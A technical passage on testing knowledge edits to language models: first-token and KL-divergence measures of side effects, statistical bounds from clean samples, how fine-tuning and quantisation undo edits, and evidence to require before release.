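Suppose a model gives "Emmanuel" a 90% probability as the first word of the French president's name before an edit and 60% afterwards. It would still usually answer correctly, and an exact-match test would record no change. If all other words are grouped together, the KL divergence is

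0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

One experiment tested which scores respond to damage by making 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT while varying λ, the weight MEMIT gives to old facts. The fourth and fifth columns show the new measures, and the fifth uses k = 1.

| λ | Exact answer | Old answer likelier than new | KL divergence | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 21.3% | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
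| 1,500,000 | 22.2% | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 15,000 (usual setting) | 23.4% | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 150 | 23.0% | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

At the usual setting, the standard CounterFact score fell by less than two points, although the most likely first token changed on 23% of the questions. Methods that had looked alike also differed on the new measures. On ZsRE, AlphaEdit had a higher token-matching score than MEMIT (45.3% versus 43.3%), but it kept the same first token on 32.6% of questions, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT. Even WISE, which had perfect locality in its designers' own ZsRE tests, kept the same first token on 53.1%.

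These measures depend only on the first token of an answer, so they count a harmless switch from "Emmanuel Macron" to "The president is Emmanuel Macron" as a change, and they miss an answer that starts the same way and then goes wrong. They are probably best used as a quick first pass over many questions, after which someone reads in full the answers flagged as changed.

### What a clean test shows

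Suppose an edit changes a fraction p of the answers to out-of-scope queries. The chance that n independent queries all miss the changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% limit used earlier, roughly three divided by the sample size:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 queries, the bound is about 0.1%, so a million similar queries could include from zero to about 1,000 changed answers. A few failures would raise the bound only moderately.

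| Changed answers among 3,000 queries | Upper bound per million similar queries |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | about 1,600 |
| 3 | about 2,600 |
| 10 | about 5,700 |

The calculation requires independent queries. If a tester writes ten wordings for each of 300 facts, and an edit tends to change all ten or none, the 3,000 queries count as only about 300 and the bound is closer to 1%. Trying several versions of an edit and keeping the one that passes also weakens the result. An edit that changes 0.1% of answers has a 5% chance of passing, but if a developer tries 20 such edits, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer therefore needs a fresh set of queries to test the final version.

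*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) applies a similar test to a whole family of edits. On SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, the permitted edits could change 21,874 chosen numbers in the output layer. A text opening counted as a failure if any permitted edit could change a prediction that had to stay the same. In one setting, none of 8,192 fresh openings failed, and the paper gives an upper bound of 0.121% on the risk, more cautious than the 0.037% from the simple formula. Such a certificate would let a developer test once, then make any edit in the family. So far it covers only changes to the output layer of a small model, which may be too limited for many factual edits.

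If an edit form can produce only a fixed list of prompts, a developer can test them all without estimating error rates from a sample. For example, a head-of-government form that covers 200 countries in ten languages can produce 2,000 prompts. Running each prompt once is enough to check those exact prompts, as long as the model always picks its most likely token. If the model samples tokens at random, a prompt it answers wrongly 5% of the time will usually pass a single run.

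Neither result covers inputs unlike those tested. The sampling bound assumes that future queries come from the same mixture as the sample. If 1% of them are of a new kind, such as questions in a language missing from the sample, the edit could change all of those answers, which would raise the upper limit from about 1,000 per million to about 11,000. Testing a closed list of 2,000 prompts doesn't show how the edit affects any other prompt, even one that differs from a tested prompt by one word. Extending a result to untested inputs requires a proof about how the model behaves between the tested ones. Provable repair can supply such a proof for some small networks, but nobody has one for a large language model.

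### Changes after the test

Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it, and this can undo the edits. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested 254 combinations of models, editors and training methods. The table shows how many of 1,000 ZsRE edits worked before and after fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning questions unrelated to the edits.

| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
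|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10% | 84.53% | 98.74% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.31% | 84.74% | 98.98% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.38% | 46.52% | 10.22% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.23% | 50.45% | 24.36% |

Cheng and colleagues call AlphaEdit's fall to 50.45% the largest, although full fine-tuning reduced the figure for the same edits to 24.36%. They suspect that AlphaEdit is vulnerable because it protects the model's existing knowledge by writing edits in directions that this knowledge hardly uses. Later training can change those directions with little effect on its own objective.

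When fine-tuning erases an edit, the model doesn't necessarily return to its old answer. One edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning, the model answered "London".

*On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) compared edited facts with facts that GPT-2 XL learned in its original training. The original facts stayed at about 80% through four kinds of fine-tuning, while edited facts generally did worse.

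The two studies disagree about whether freezing some layers during fine-tuning protects edits. Wen and Zhang found that when they trained only the layers after the 40th in a 48-layer model, the edited facts survived as well as the original ones did. Cheng and colleagues tested 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 and found that edit success on CounterFact was 90.55% after fine-tuning every layer but only 60.30% after fine-tuning just the unedited ones. They think that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each. Wen and Zhang also used a different model and changed only one layer per edit, which may help explain the disagreement. For now, developers can't rely on freezing layers and have to test the edits again after fine-tuning.

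Compression causes similar trouble. Developers often quantise a model to save memory, storing each weight as one of a limited number of values. If the weights span a range R and each gets b bits, the values are R/(2ᵇ − 1) apart. With a range of 0.3, the gap is 0.02 at four bits and about 0.0012 at eight. *CACHE-UK* (2026), a paper on financial facts, notes that rounding can erase an edit if all its weight changes are smaller than the gap. In practice, some weights will be close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it, so part of the edit may survive in a distorted form. With four-bit models, the older editors in that paper almost always succeeded on the edited question but on only 12% to 22% of paraphrases.

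*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) found that edits deteriorated as compression increased. When compression involved deleting weights, it was generally better to compress before editing. Edits behind a gate may withstand compression better. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), gates that make a model forget chosen material kept most of their effect after quantisation, but that is a different task from teaching it a new fact.

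### Evidence to require before release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to the AI software in medical devices before manufacturers make them. Under its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. The guidance is not binding and applies only to medical devices, but the approach suits knowledge editing because developers would set the limits and pass marks before making an edit.

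A developer could ask for the following evidence.

1. A declared scope. The developer writes down which answers should change, which should stay the same and which are disputed. This corresponds to the description of modifications in an FDA plan.
2. In-scope checks in free generation. The model writes whole answers in the format that users will see. Yang and colleagues showed how much an easier test can hide.
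3. Near-miss and negated prompts. The findings of Takahashi and colleagues suggest starting with other facts about the same subject, especially those with similar relations. The negation results are a reason to include "is not". For every prompt, the comparison should be with the model before the edit, as Liu and colleagues recommend.
4. General-ability tests, including some in the edited domain. One test is not enough. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports damage in models whose general accuracy had held steady. Its measure, AURC, is a standard score for how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and lower is better. It rose by 0.107 after a gentle form of LoRA editing and by 0.005 in a control.
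5. Retesting after any later fine-tuning or compression. Cheng and colleagues supply the main reason. The test should use the exact version that will run in production.
6. Monitoring and rollback. The FDA guidance asks manufacturers how they will release an update and monitor its performance in use. For rollback, the developer needs either the old weights or an edit that comes out cleanly. In one of the designs by Sutton and colleagues, each edit is one row and one column in an added block, so deleting them removes it.

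The next table applies the list to the same change of prime minister in two products.

| Evidence | Form with 200 countries in ten languages | General chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Declared scope | Ten prompts should change and 1,990 should not | A partial list, with disputed cases such as the Conservative leader |
| In-scope checks | Run all ten prompts | Sample many wordings, and questions that use the fact indirectly |
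| Near-miss and negated prompts | The other 199 countries are already on the list, and the form can't produce "is not" | The monarch, past prime ministers, other countries' leaders and negated statements |
| General ability | Unnecessary if the model does nothing else | Mathematics, instruction-following, long answers and confidence |
| Retesting | Rerun 2,000 prompts | Repeat everything with fresh samples |
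| Monitoring and rollback | Compare the answers with an official list and restore the old weights if needed | Compare old and edited models on a sample of live queries |

The ten languages are worth checking even for the form, because an edit made in English may not reach the other nine. If it doesn't, the developer can see from the full run which prompts failed, and either correct the failures or withhold those languages.

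The chat assistant's developer has to decide which subjects to sample. Suppose 1% of the assistant's queries are about British politics. A random sample of 3,000 queries would include about 30 of them, and even if the edit changed none of those answers, the upper bound for that subject would still be nearly 10%. A separate sample of 3,000 questions about British politics, also with no changes, would lower it to 0.1%. The developer would need a similar sample for every other subject where a mistake would matter, and would have to identify those subjects in advance.

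Monitoring the assistant is also slow to detect side effects. If an edit changed 0.1% of answers and reviewers compared the old and edited models on 500 random queries a day, they would have a 39% chance of seeing a changed answer on the first day. If the assistant handled a million queries that day, users would receive about 1,000 changed answers.
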